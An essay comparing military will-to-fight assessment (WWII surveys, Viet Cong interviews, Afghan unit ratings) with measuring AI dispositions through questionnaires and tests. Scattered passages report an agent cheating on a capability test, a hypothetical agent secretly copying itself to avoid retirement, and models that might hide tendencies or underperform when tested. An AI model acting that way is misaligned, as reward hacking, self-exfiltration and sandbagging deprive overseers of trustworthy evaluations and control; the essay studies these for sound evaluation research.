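# Lessons from Military Will-to-Fight Assessment for Measuring AI Dispositions

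## Will to fight and AI propensities defined

In will-to-fight assessment, military analysts try to judge whether soldiers, units and governments will fight, as distinct from whether they have the numbers and weapons to do so. Analysts have worked on this problem since the Second World War, using surveys, ratings, staged tests, records of conduct and computer models. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) have recently faced a similar problem. They can often show that a system is able to deceive its user, but they also want to know whether it is inclined to.

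After the Afghan army collapsed in 2021 and the Ukrainian army held in 2022, officials publicly distinguished will to fight from capacity to fight. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2022 (*Senate Hearing 117-960*), Senator Angus King conceded to two intelligence chiefs that will to fight is much harder to assess than the number of tanks. One of them, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier of the Defense Intelligence Agency, answered that will to fight and capacity to fight are separate questions.

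### Will to fight, morale, cohesion and discipline

Recent writers on will to fight tend to borrow their definitions from RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces. *Structuring Cultural Analyses* (Connable, 2022) gives the definition for military units as "the disposition and decision to fight, act, or persevere when needed". For nations, will to fight is a government's determination to sustain military and other operations for some objective even as success looks less likely or the necessary sacrifices grow.

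The national definition, from RAND (2018), covers governments but not societies. It applies only after a government has gone to war, so it excludes a country's willingness to enter one. "Fighting" includes cyberattacks, information warfare and economic pressure. Michael Linick, a retired colonel whom RAND interviewed, said that will at this level is a political and economic matter and "not a personal issue of bravery". A unit can therefore remain willing to fight even when the state behind it is losing. Connable recounts that in 1975, as South Vietnam's army was collapsing, its 18th Division fought ferociously near Xuan Loc and, with some support, held off a force three times its size.

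Morale is the older word and has more meanings. Manning's *Morale and Cohesion in Military Psychiatry* lists many of them. A U.S. Army field manual on leadership defined morale as the soldier's mental, emotional and spiritual state. Edward Munson, who organised the Army's Morale Branch in the First World War, defined it as determination to succeed in the purpose for which a man has trained or his group exists. Lord Moran thought of it as the ability to do a job to the limit of one's capacity whatever the circumstances. For Tamotsu Shibutani, a group has high morale when it performs consistently and well, which makes it hard to use morale to explain why a group performs well. Manning defines it as the enthusiasm and persistence with which a member of a group takes part in its prescribed activities. Most of the military definitions include soldiers' confidence and commitment at a given time,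 and the word is most useful in that sense.

Cohesion means the bonds that hold a group together. General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief of staff in the early 1980s, defined it as a bonding of soldiers that, under stress, sustains their will and their commitment to one another, the unit and the mission. Manning notes that academic psychologists mostly used the term more narrowly, to mean whether the members of a group like each other. This difference led to the common division between social cohesion, which is liking, and task cohesion, which is shared commitment to the job. Military writers also separate horizontal bonds among peers from vertical bonds between soldiers and the leaders they see every day. They use *esprit de corps* to mean pride in a larger body such as a regiment.

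Discipline is obedience that an organisation trains and enforces. RAND's model of a unit's will, a long list of factors that may strengthen or weaken it, includes discipline, coercion and persuasion as means of control. Moran thought it important to distinguish discipline from morale. He contrasted the soldier who does his duty without constant threats with the British soldiers of the Peninsular War, who did theirs because they feared flogging more than death. Both kinds of soldier stand in the line and fire, so they look the same from a distance.

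Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018), in *Will to Fight*, the RAND study of military units, found no generally accepted definition of will to fight and no common definitions of morale, cohesion or discipline. McIntyre (2026), in *Preventing an Unacknowledged Assumption*, reports that military doctrine still lacks an accepted definition of will to fight, and Bills (2026), in *The Will to Fight*, complains that analysts apply the phrase inconsistently. The colonel responsible for the U.S. Army's morale and recreation programme in Iraq called his own answer about what morale means "squishy" in Stars and Stripes' *The many definitions of troop morale*.

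The definition of morale determines what an analyst measures. A battalion might be exhausted, homesick and gloomy, yet have held its position for three weeks without a desertion. An analyst using the field manual would give the men a questionnaire about how they feel and report that morale is low. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors in Warfare*, Jonathan Fennell, a historian at King's College London, rejects definitions that rest mainly on mood and defines morale as willingness to act as an authority requires. An analyst using his definition would count the men who avoid duty and report that the same battalion's morale is good.

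Fennell tried something like this on the British Second Army in north-west Europe in 1944–45. He turned military censors' summaries of soldiers' letters into a weekly morale score, from 3 for "excellent" to −3 for "very low", and compared it with the combined rate of sickness, battle exhaustion, desertion, absence without leave and self-inflicted wounds. The correlation was −0.949, so the rate was almost always low in weeks when the score was high. This strong correlation doesn't settle which definition is better, because the censors had already reduced the letters to a verdict on "morale", and nobody can tell from the score how far they were judging the men's spirits and how far their readiness to go on.

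### What a disposition is

RAND's definition for military units uses the word "disposition". *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) takes the same term from philosophy to describe what AI tests ought to measure. A disposition is a property that consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions. For example, a wine glass standing safely on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough, though that may never happen. An apple's redness is different because anyone can see it now.

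Voudouris and colleagues adopt three of the requirements that philosophers place on any serious account of dispositions. One is that a disposition must have a causal basis. When a glass breaks, for example, a property of the glass (its material) and a feature of the situation (the force of the blow) together cause the breakage. An investigator does not need to understand the physics and can simply keep the type of glass the same, vary the force, and record how the chance of breaking changes.

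Dispositions also come in degrees. Glass is more fragile than oak, and the chance that either breaks rises gradually with the force of the blow. So "will this unit fight?" is a poor question on its own, since nearly any unit will fight under some conditions and stop under others.

The remaining feature is comparability. One glass can be more fragile than another even if the two have never been struck with the same force. We can compare them because force has a unit. Danger, shame and loyalty have none, so comparing a battalion that has only known barracks with one that has spent a month under shellfire requires someone to judge how the two situations correspond. Comparing two AI systems that met different temptations requires the same kind of judgement. Voudouris and colleagues admit that AI research has no mature theory of which conditions matter, but they are somewhat encouraged by the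 history of the thermometer, whose makers got useful readings while holding mistaken theories of heat.

In RAND's wording for military units, "when needed" supplies the condition, though only vaguely. A unit has a disposition even while it is asleep, whereas a decision is an event, so an analyst can assess only the disposition before the battle. Connable advises analysts to treat dispositions as likelihoods, and adds that culture influences what people choose without dictating it. Voudouris and colleagues, however, hold that a disposition is more than a statistical regularity, and that measuring one means committing to a view about which conditions produce the behaviour. Suppose a unit has held its ground in nine engagements out of ten, but the nine were skirmishes and it broke in the only armoured assault it ever faced. An estimate that the unit is 90 per cent likely to hold would match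 its record but would be a poor guide to how it will behave in the next armoured assault.

RAND's national definition is closer to the philosophers' model, though probably unintentionally. It specifies the conditions that matter, falling prospects of success and rising sacrifice, and the RAND study grades governments by how they respond to them, much as an engineer might test glasses. Will is strong if a government persists whatever happens, conditional if its determination declines slowly as sacrifices increase, and weak if it declines quickly.

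### Capabilities and propensities

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before the user's messages, for example telling the model to act as a bank's assistant and discuss only banking. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, says an AI evaluation needs a specific property to test, a method of gathering evidence about it, and a way of drawing conclusions from that evidence.

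CeSIA defines a model's capabilities as what it can do and its propensities as what it tends to do. These definitions work for most purposes, but they give a tester little help in telling the two apart. Voudouris and colleagues treat both as dispositions and distinguish them more sharply, by which features of the situation affect them. Capabilities vary with the demands of the task, meaning whatever makes success harder, while propensities vary with incentives, in a broad sense that includes how a request is framed, who seems to be asking, and whether anyone seems to be watching.

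Voudouris and colleagues discuss only AI systems, so applying their definitions to a soldier is an inference, though a straightforward one. A rifleman's capability shows in how his hit rate falls as targets become more distant, smaller or faster, or as the light fades. His propensity to fire shows in how his behaviour changes with the danger to himself, the presence of his comrades, his orders and his doubts about who he is aiming at. He may be an excellent shot at four hundred metres and still never fire at a person. No amount of time on the range would reveal this, because the targets don't shoot back and soldiers have no qualms about hitting them.

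The same distinction applies to deception by language models. CeSIA describes the capability as having several parts: composing a believable falsehood, predicting how a lie will affect the listener, and keeping track of what to withhold. To test it, a tester could make the task harder by giving the listener more background knowledge or by asking for a story that must hold up under more questions. To test the propensity, the tester would keep the difficulty fixed and vary what the model stands to gain by lying, or what it has read about monitoring. A model could score near the top on the capability test and still hardly ever lie in the propensity test.

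An example from Voudouris and colleagues shows how easily a test can measure something other than the propensity it is named for. They set out to measure a propensity for honesty under pressure, but they propose to record whether the model gives procedural advice that its rules forbid. A model may refuse such advice honestly or dishonestly ("I don't know how" would be a lie if it does know), and it may also give the advice honestly. The conditions they suggest varying are sensible: how far the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of oversight. But the test would measure compliance with forbidden requests and call it honesty. Measures of soldiers' "morale" have had the same labelling problem for a century.

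### Cases that strain the distinction

Military training complicates the distinction between capability and will because it can increase both. A recruit who has spent months with a rifle hits more often, and he is also more confident and so more willing to use it. RAND's list of influences on will includes individual competence and the unit's skills and training, so capability contributes to will. The two are still distinct, just as a child's height and weight are distinct even though they rise together. In principle, an examiner could test the recruit before and after training, varying the distance with the danger fixed and then the danger with the distance fixed, to see whether his response to distance, to danger, or to both had changed.

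Some conditions act as both demands and incentives. Enemy fire makes it harder to aim and also gives a man reason to keep his head down, and outside a staged exercise nobody can vary one effect without the other. If fewer men shoot back under heavy fire, the count alone can't show whether skill, will or both failed. Voudouris and colleagues leave room for this when they say that demands and incentives may not be the only sensible way to divide up a situation, and they mention time to deliberate and uncertainty as further dimensions. The distinction seems better suited to sorting the effects of a condition than to sorting whole conditions, and even less suited to sorting whole acts.

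Truthfulness in AI models depends on both capability and propensity. A model gives true answers when it knows the truth and reports what it knows. CeSIA points out that if a new model makes more true statements than its predecessor, it may have become more honest, or it may simply know more. Some propensities may also go undetected until a model is capable of acting on them. A weak system that "seeks power" has no means of getting any, so its tests show no sign of the propensity.

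A refusal can look like an inability. A soldier who doesn't fire may be frightened or unwilling to kill, or he may have seen no target, or his rifle may have jammed, and an observer fifty metres away would record the same thing in each case. Similarly, a language model that declines to describe the synthesis of a poison may know the steps. Voudouris and colleagues take this case seriously because a capable system might never show the dangerous behaviour under any conditions that are ethical to set up. They propose testing the system on harmless tasks with the same structure as the forbidden one and extrapolating from the results, much as engineers estimate a material's breaking strength without breaking it. The extrapolation is only as reliable as the claim that the tasks share a structure, and they call establishing that claim the main scientific challenge.

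A capability test can also end up measuring propensity. CeSIA cites a test of AI research skills in which an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) built on OpenAI's o1 cheated instead of solving the task. An evaluator can learn something about the agent's inclinations from that run, but nothing definite about whether it could have done the work.

The result of a disposition test also depends on which system is tested. Voudouris and colleagues observe that a fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, but someone who drops the box and finds the glass intact has learned about the glass and the box together. Similarly, for a commercial AI system, "the model" may mean the trained program alone, the program with its system prompt, or the full product with filters that block harmful answers before the user sees them. A good result for one may not hold for the others.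 Voudouris and colleagues see no universally correct choice, but they want testers to say which one they tested. They think safety testers may need to examine the bare program more closely, because a strong enough shake can break the glass inside its box.

Moran's flogged soldiers raise the same question for armies. RAND counts coercion and discipline among the influences on a unit's will, so its assessment covers the men together with the threat that keeps them in line. An analyst can reasonably use it to predict what the unit will do next week under its present officers, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting what the men will do once those officers are dead or have fled.

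## Surveys and interviews of soldiers, prisoners and models

The most direct way to learn about people's dispositions is to ask them. During the Second World War, the U.S. Army's Research Branch, under the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, gave questionnaires to more than half a million soldiers. Stouffer and his colleagues began publishing the results in 1949 as *The American Soldier*. The Social Science Research Council, which oversaw the volumes, says they draw on more than 200 separate studies.

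The researchers could check some of the answers against what happened to the soldiers. Those who felt committed to their role, or who approved of the Army, were more likely to be promoted and less likely to end up in the guardhouse or the psychiatric ward. But better-educated men also did well, even though they approved of the Army less than other men did, so approval alone did not reliably predict who would succeed.

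### Attitudes before Normandy

Before the invasion of France in 1944, the Research Branch questioned 12,295 enlisted men in 108 rifle companies and 34 heavy weapons companies, which carried machine guns and mortars. *The Function in Combat of Attitudes Toward War with Specific Nations* (Truman, 1951) reports that the researchers scored each company on three attitudes. One was willingness for combat, which they measured by asking men how they felt about getting into a battle zone and about fighting the Germans. Once the companies were in Normandy, the researchers counted each company's non-battle casualties, meaning all medical losses other than dead and wounded. Many of these were psychological.

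Companies with worse attitudes had more non-battle casualties. Manning gives a correlation of −0.33 between morale before the invasion and the rate of these casualties, and −0.41 for the heavy weapons companies. If a division commander had sorted his rifle companies into thirds by score, the lowest third would later have had 62 per cent more non-battle casualties than the highest. Truman adds that the pattern appeared within 10 of the 12 regiments. Companies in the same regiment usually fight near each other, in the same weather and against much the same enemy, so harder conditions are less likely to explain the low scorers' losses.

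This is a rare check of predictive validity, meaning whether a test result forecasts behaviour outside the test. The questionnaire scores were modestly predictive, with a correlation of −0.33, which means that they account for about 11 per cent of the variation between companies. A commander choosing which three of his nine rifle companies to hold in reserve would have done better using the scores than drawing lots, but he would often have been wrong if he had used them to predict whether a particular company would crack.

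Truman warns that bad attitudes may not have caused the losses, because poor leadership or poor physical condition could have produced both. Attitudes could still help forecast casualties in that case, but improving them might not reduce casualties. Non-battle casualties are also an odd measure of fighting, because a man who spent a week in his foxhole without firing a shot would count as a success.

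A companion study followed individual soldiers from training into combat. The men whose combat performance platoon leaders rated above average had tended to show better attitudes to combat during training. They had also tended to show better attitudes to the war in general, but this difference was too small to be statistically reliable. According to Truman, no other wartime study connected individual soldiers' attitudes with their performance.

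Soldiers' own explanations of why they fought were less helpful. Both officers and men rated patriotism and war aims low among their reasons for fighting, though Truman notes that combat troops had a strong taboo against idealistic talk, which may have influenced these answers. In three Pacific divisions, the men with the strongest convictions about the war also said they were the most ready for more combat, even after the researchers allowed for how fit the men felt. This evidence is weaker than the Normandy comparison because readiness was also measured by questionnaire. Still, it suggests that a survey can be useful even when respondents misunderstand their own motives, as long as their answers vary with their conduct.

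Attitudes can also change between training and combat. Men fighting the Japanese were much less vindictive towards them than soldiers still in the United States or serving in Europe. An analyst who surveyed soldiers in a training camp would have overestimated how much they would hate the Japanese once they were fighting in the Pacific.

Later researchers could seldom check their surveys against soldiers' behaviour in battle. Brown (1975), in *The American Volunteer Soldier*, surveyed four battalions (infantry, tank, airborne and ranger) two years after the United States ended the draft, and obtained 358 usable questionnaires. Brown calls inferring combat behaviour from attitudes "an impossible task", but then concludes that volunteers would fight as well as draftees or better, which nothing in the survey could have disproved.

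### Prisoners and defectors

Intelligence officers cannot survey an enemy army, so they have to rely on people who have left it. Between August 1964 and December 1968, RAND's Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Project held about 2,400 interviews with Vietnamese who knew the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam) or the North Vietnamese army. The interview reports fill some 62,000 pages, according to the foreword of a study by Kellen, one of the analysts. RAND's first report, in 1965, drew mainly on interviews with 145 prisoners, defectors and suspects. The report described its analysis as preliminary, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department had already heard briefings on it.

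Leon Gouré, the project's best-known analyst, told American commanders that the Viet Cong were demoralised and that a little more bombing would defeat them. Konrad Kellen read the same interviews and concluded the opposite. *Could one man have shortened the Vietnam War?* traces Kellen's change of mind to an interview with a senior Viet Cong captain. Early in the interview, the captain said the Viet Cong could not win. Some pages later, he said the Americans could not win either. Someone who read only the first answer would have thought he was defeated, but he appears to have expected a stalemate, which would not have been a reason to surrender.

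Journalists have told this story with hindsight, and partly in Kellen's own words. In an interview replayed in Gladwell's *Saigon, 1965*, Kellen calls Gouré "extremely partisan" for South Vietnam and adds that this was part of his job. But RAND also acknowledged the disagreement, in a note it attached to the released reports in 1975. It conceded that readers could find "totally different implications for U.S. operations" in the reports, and compared the internal debate to the one then dividing the country.

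The people analysts interview may not resemble the rest of the army, and analysts may find in the interviews what they already believe. Gouré and Kellen had the same transcripts, so an unrepresentative sample cannot explain why they disagreed. But it could have misled them both, and they would not have discovered this by arguing with each other.

Gouré's later work shows how a sample made up only of defectors can mislead. *Inducements and Deterrents to Defection* (Goure, 1968) ranked the motives of 125 defectors by how often they mentioned each one. Personal hardship came first, then fear of being killed, then the family's economic troubles. Fighters who stayed were presumably also tired, frightened and worried about their families. Without interviews with them, nobody can tell whether hardship set defectors apart or was common throughout the Viet Cong. Carrier and Thomson (1966), in *Viet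 Cong Motivation and Morale*, had personnel cards for more than a thousand people, but all of them had also defected to the government.

A sample that includes only people who left the enemy's ranks exaggerates discontent, but it may also miss some, so it may not always make the enemy look weaker than he is. Gouré also found that people delayed defecting because the Viet Cong watched them and because they feared how the South Vietnamese government would treat them. Some discontented fighters must therefore have remained in the ranks, where interviewers could not reach them.

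German intelligence at Verdun in 1916 relied on a bad sample and also misread good evidence. Its officers questioned French prisoners who had just come out of one of the worst bombardments of the war, found them demoralised, and took them as typical of the French army. They also saw troops leaving the line and inferred that the men were deserting, because they already expected the French to collapse. The French command was in fact rotating its divisions through the battle so that none would stay long enough to break.

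The two problems also need different remedies. Correcting the sample requires information about people who stayed, for example from captured letters or villagers. To correct the reading, two analysts could write down which answers would count as evidence of high morale, then code the same transcripts separately. The Dupuy Institute's *Saigon, 1965* (2016) treats the second problem as less serious, since analysts with different backgrounds may each find something the others miss. That seems right as long as an organisation keeps more than one analyst and commanders hear from each of them. In this case commanders may have heard only Gouré's reading, since by Gladwell's account he gave the briefings.

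### Polls of citizens

In the World Values Survey, academics in dozens of countries remind members of the public that everyone hopes there will not be another war, and then ask them to answer yes or no to the question "would you be willing to fight for your country?" Gallup International used similar wording in 64 countries in late 2014, and about 61 per cent of respondents said yes. The figure was 74 per cent in Finland, 62 per cent in Ukraine, 59 per cent in Russia and 15 per cent in the Netherlands.

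A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, but these questions don't specify the conditions. A Dutch respondent may be imagining an expedition to another continent while a Finn imagines a Russian invasion, so the gap between their answers could reflect the situations they imagine as well as their dispositions. The near-tie between Ukraine and Russia also would not have let anyone in 2014 predict how each country's citizens would respond to the war that followed.

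The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians what they would do in a specific situation, a Russian military intervention in their own town or village. In December 2021, 33 per cent said they would resist with weapons. In a second poll on 5–13 February 2022, which ended less than two weeks before the invasion, 37 per cent said so, and about 58 per cent said they would resist in some way, armed or not.

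The February poll correctly suggested that Russia would meet wide resistance. Ukraine's defence minister reported that about 100,000 people joined the Territorial Defence Forces in the first ten days or so. But the poll was far too high as a forecast of how many people would fight. Its 37 per cent of adults amounts to more than ten million people, while Ukraine had roughly a million in uniform that summer, including police and border guards. The comparison is a little unfair, because Russian troops never reached most towns and the army could not have armed ten million volunteers. Even so, a poll of this kind is more reliable for judging whether resolve is rising, or whether it is higher in one region than another, than for predicting how many people will fight.

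### Questionnaires for AI models

Researchers now give AI models the same sort of questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models trained to follow instructions a standard inventory of human personality, which scores traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and a questionnaire that measures self-regulation. They then gave the models tasks that psychologists use to observe behaviour. One was a card game that measures appetite for risk. Another tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion attached, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides.

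The models' questionnaire answers were fairly steady, and training a model to follow instructions made them steadier, but they predicted behaviour on the tasks poorly. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. The best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, reached 82 per cent and was the only one clearly above chance.

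The 52 per cent figure is less damning than it looks, because it measures whether models resemble people. A questionnaire could predict a model's behaviour well even if the links between answers and behaviour were the reverse of those in humans. The scarcity of reliable links of any kind is more serious. So is the result of another experiment in the same study, in which Han and colleagues instructed models to adopt an agreeable personality. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy hardly changed. A developer relying on the questionnaire would have thought the instruction had worked.

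Personality traits are broad, and a more specific question might do better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, which covered behaviours including sycophancy, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaching policy. Each set contained many conditions. In the sycophancy tests, each condition was a school or university subject, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user pushed back. They then checked whether the model's predictions were higher for the subjects in which it gave way more often.

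They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and tried to predict each model's behavior from other models' answers and behavior. If a model's answers reflect information specific to that model, they should predict its behavior better than these controls do.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
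| Its account of AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| Its account of itself, after reading the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its account of AI agents in general, after reading the questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after reading the questions | +0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

Blandfort and Pawar detected no benefit from self-knowledge when models predicted their own behaviour. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted that it would give way to pushback 0 per cent of the time in every subject. For harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. The newest and largest models described themselves no more accurately than the small ones did. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own past results, a different model made better predictions from the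 same record than the models made about themselves.

Some self-reports may fail because models behave so alike that there is little individual character to report, but this does not explain every failure. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offers some support for the explanation. Twenty models chose between tasks and then carried out the ones they chose, which makes the choice more than a statement, and all twenty had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in each set of tests was specific to the model. It was about 4 per cent for knowledge questions, so a failure of self-knowledge there means very little. But self-reports also did badly on some tests of whether agents follow company policy, where the figure was as high as 97 per cent.

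The +0.04 and the −0.33 from Normandy measure different things, so they don't show that soldiers know themselves better than models do. Stouffer's team compared companies to see which would hold up worse in the same campaign, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations to see where a given model would behave worse. Nobody asked the riflemen whether they would do worse in hedgerows or in villages, and they might have predicted this very badly. The nearest equivalent of the Normandy study would rank a hundred or more models by their answers and check whether the low scorers behave worse once in use. Neither Han and colleagues nor Blandfort and Pawar did this.

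### From answers to agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, object to the whole questionnaire method on grounds of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the property it claims to measure. Many safety assessments describe a scenario in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. The results apply to agents only if the model's answers in a chat window predict what it does when it has tools, memory and a long task.

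In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that its company will retire it tomorrow, that it has access to the file system, and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent working at that company would instead receive a stream of messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a colleague's cheerful email about a new version, and a folder of files. No one would point out that the new version will replace it, or suggest that it could copy itself. The agent would have to notice the opportunity and copy itself through many small steps, each of which might look harmless.

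They cite strong evidence from experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation and then carried them out as agents. Some of their other evidence is weaker for this purpose. For instance, they note that one way of organising a model's reasoning raised its success at a number puzzle from about 7 to as much as 74 per cent. This shows that the surrounding software changes what a model can do, but not that it changes the model's inclinations, which the questionnaires are meant to measure.

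A large difference between the two settings doesn't settle whether answers in one predict behavior in the other, either. What soldiers wrote in English training camps had some bearing on what happened later in the hedgerows of Normandy, although the conditions were very different. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is empirical and still open. They put the burden of proof on those who use questionnaires, which seems fair when the conclusion is that a system is safe.

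The best argument for asking models about their values depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared each ranking with the model's choices in some 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick one of two values every time, their stated rankings often disagreed with their choices. The researchers then let models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when stating their values, and dropped those answers. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, and more capable models tended to show closer agreement. The forced choices had apparently recorded preferences that the models barely had. Yes-or-no polls about fighting for one's country may likewise record preferences that people barely have.

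The improvement is real, but it depended on models having to choose one of two options. When they could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The dilemmas were also short written scenarios, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young include that collection among the questionnaires they criticise. The correlation of 0.7 is therefore between two sets of answers, much as the Pacific surveys linked soldiers' convictions to their stated readiness.

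Indirect questions help a little. When Blandfort and Pawar asked a model in which of two situations it would behave worse, instead of asking for a rate, the correlation rose from +0.04 to +0.22, perhaps because the answer no longer incriminated the model. Having a model act in newly written scenarios that resembled the real tests was not reliably better than asking it questions. The correlation averaged only +0.14, though it reached +0.56 for one set of tests, on agents that act against their company's interests. Questions are also easy to run and can cover situations that would be dangerous to stage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves think that a good questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chat, where giving an answer is the behaviour at issue.

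For AI agents, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose deliberately training a model to have a known bad tendency, giving it the questionnaire, and seeing whether its answers reveal the tendency. Researchers would repeat this with different tendencies and different software around the model. An army could hardly assemble a battalion of soldiers known to be cowards for such a check, so Stouffer's team had to wait for an invasion to find out whether its questions worked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that a model could still give the right answers if it recognises the questionnaire as a test and has reason to hide what it would do.

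## Ratings of Afghan units and average benchmark scores

Questionnaires rely on self-reports from soldiers or models, but an outsider can instead observe and grade them. For years, the United States graded the Afghan army and police force it was building, which it hoped to leave in charge of the country's security. People who test AI models do something similar when they give a model a fixed set of questions and publish its average score.

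### The Capability Milestone ratings

American and allied forces used their first grading scheme for Afghan units, the Capability Milestone system, from July 2005 to April 2010. Much of what the public knows about it comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an office Congress created to oversee American spending there. SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) was the first independent evaluation of the scheme.

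Each month, American and allied soldiers graded the Afghan army battalion or police district they worked with from 1 (best) to 4. Some of these raters were mentors, who advised the unit, and others were partners, who also shared its area and planned and carried out operations with it. A unit at level 1 was supposed to manage its main mission with limited coalition help, and officials publicly described such units as capable of "independent operations". Regional commands gathered the grades and sent them to the allied joint command, whose staff combined them into a briefing. Summaries went on to the president and Congress. In March 2010, 34 of 150 army units and 15 of 130 police units held the top grade.

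Raters assessed the police with a checklist covering personnel, equipment, facilities, training, and skill in functions such as command and intelligence. Counts of men, training and equipment made up 70 per cent of the measures, and the rest came from 156 questions answered "yes", "no" or "not observed". Army raters reported more loosely on personnel, command and control, training, supply, and the amount and condition of equipment, and added an overall judgement. Counts made up half of the factors in the army rating.

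Willingness to fight was not one of these categories, and none of them required anyone to consider it. A rater who doubted a unit's will to fight could say so in a narrative or let the doubt influence his overall judgement, and commanders could raise or lower the grade that the police checklist produced.

The counts often made units look better than they were. One army battalion had 796 authorised posts and 795 soldiers assigned to them, so it received the top grade for personnel. Only 469 were present for duty, which would have earned a 3. In Bati Kot, a top-rated police district, the auditors found ten vehicles and three capable drivers, but the rating had counted only the vehicles. A police mentor in Kunduz complained that the form gave a grade that "indicates a much higher level of competence than I am trying to report". The missing soldiers were probably the best evidence of will in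 the files, since some of them had left without permission, but the personnel grade did not take their absence into account.

Raters also used different definitions. Three documents from the winter of 2009–10 each defined level 1 differently, and only one specified the kinds of coalition support that a top-rated unit could still need. Some raters barely saw the units they graded. After taking on an extra battalion, a mentor team in Kabul sometimes telephoned its police districts instead of visiting them, but it continued to submit grades. In December 2009, 32 of 72 police assessments never arrived. Headquarters reused old grades for some missing assessments, in a few cases for as long as four months, while the Defense Department's reports to Congress put unassessed police units at the lowest level.

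### Losing the top grade

The auditors followed the grades from February 2009 to January 2010. In that time, 20 of the 51 army battalions that had held the top grade dropped at least one level, as did 22 of the 31 top-rated police districts. By the end, 11 of the 20 battalions had regained the top grade, but only 4 of the 22 districts had.

A top grade was therefore a poor guide to a unit's grade a few months later, though the figures don't show why. SIGAR attributes the police downgrades to men leaving, transfers and a lack of continued mentoring. In the army, top-rated battalions were downgraded about as often as battalions in general (39 per cent compared with 38), so the figures don't show that losing mentors was the cause. Some grades may have changed because different raters judged the units differently.

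The mentors' own reports are more revealing than the ratings. A team in the north wrote that the police "will simply stop doing what we asked them to do" as soon as the mentors left the area, especially on security and patrolling. This describes a disposition and the condition it depends on. The rating could hardly have detected it, because mentors graded units while working with them, and a police district that patrolled only under supervision would have looked much like one that patrolled anyway.

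Baghlan-e Jadid, a police district in northern Afghanistan, was the only place where the coalition tried removing all its support. The district reached the top grade, level 1, in August 2008 and kept it for nine months. In June 2009 it "graduated". Every mentor left and nobody assessed the district again, so the coalition did not record how the police performed without support. The March 2010 briefing still listed the district as level 1. When SIGAR's auditors asked to visit in February 2010, American mentors said the district was not secure. An official at headquarters told them it was "overrun with insurgents" and that in his opinion the police force had "withered away to the point that it barely functions".

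Afghan units knew that a high grade could mean losing some or all of their mentors, who brought protection, expertise, supplies, money and prestige. At the top grade, battalions kept only a smaller mentor team, and police districts were to lose theirs after a period of monitoring. Members of a team that checked top-rated army units reported that the Afghans feared the grade would mean "you're on your own". An AI model could likewise have an incentive to underperform on a test if it predicted that a high score would lead to outcomes it tends to avoid.

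SIGAR's evidence for this incentive comes from statements by mentors and officials, and it does not say how many units held back. The effect might have been small, since the system relied so heavily on counting men and trucks. Even so, analysts could not simply correct the grades downwards, because the personnel figures made units look better than they were while the threat of losing mentors gave units a reason to look worse.

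### The later rating tools

In April 2010 the joint command replaced the milestones with the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool, or CUAT. According to SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), Afghan units supplied figures on personnel, equipment and training, which now included the number of men present for duty. Coalition advisers used the figures to write an overall assessment and 14 narrower ones, and gave each a colour-coded grade.

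The CUAT did require advisers to comment on morale, but under the heading of leadership, along with the leaders' competence and whether they were present and took part in operations. All of this went into a single leadership grade, so a dispirited battalion with an able commander could have received the same colour as a confident battalion whose commander was seldom there.

The new tool left more to the advisers' judgement, as SIGAR was recommending at the time, but the command did not tell them how much detail to provide. Advisers in the north often answered "yes" or "no", while those in the west wrote at length and sometimes missed the question. New teams tended to grade a unit lower than their predecessors had. Officials attributed this to the new teams' lack of access to earlier observations, and some regional commanders began reviewing assessments to prevent drops that the advisers had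 not justified. Headquarters checked every grade that changed but lacked the staff to check those that stayed the same, so an adviser with new doubts about a unit had more to explain than one who repeated the old grade.

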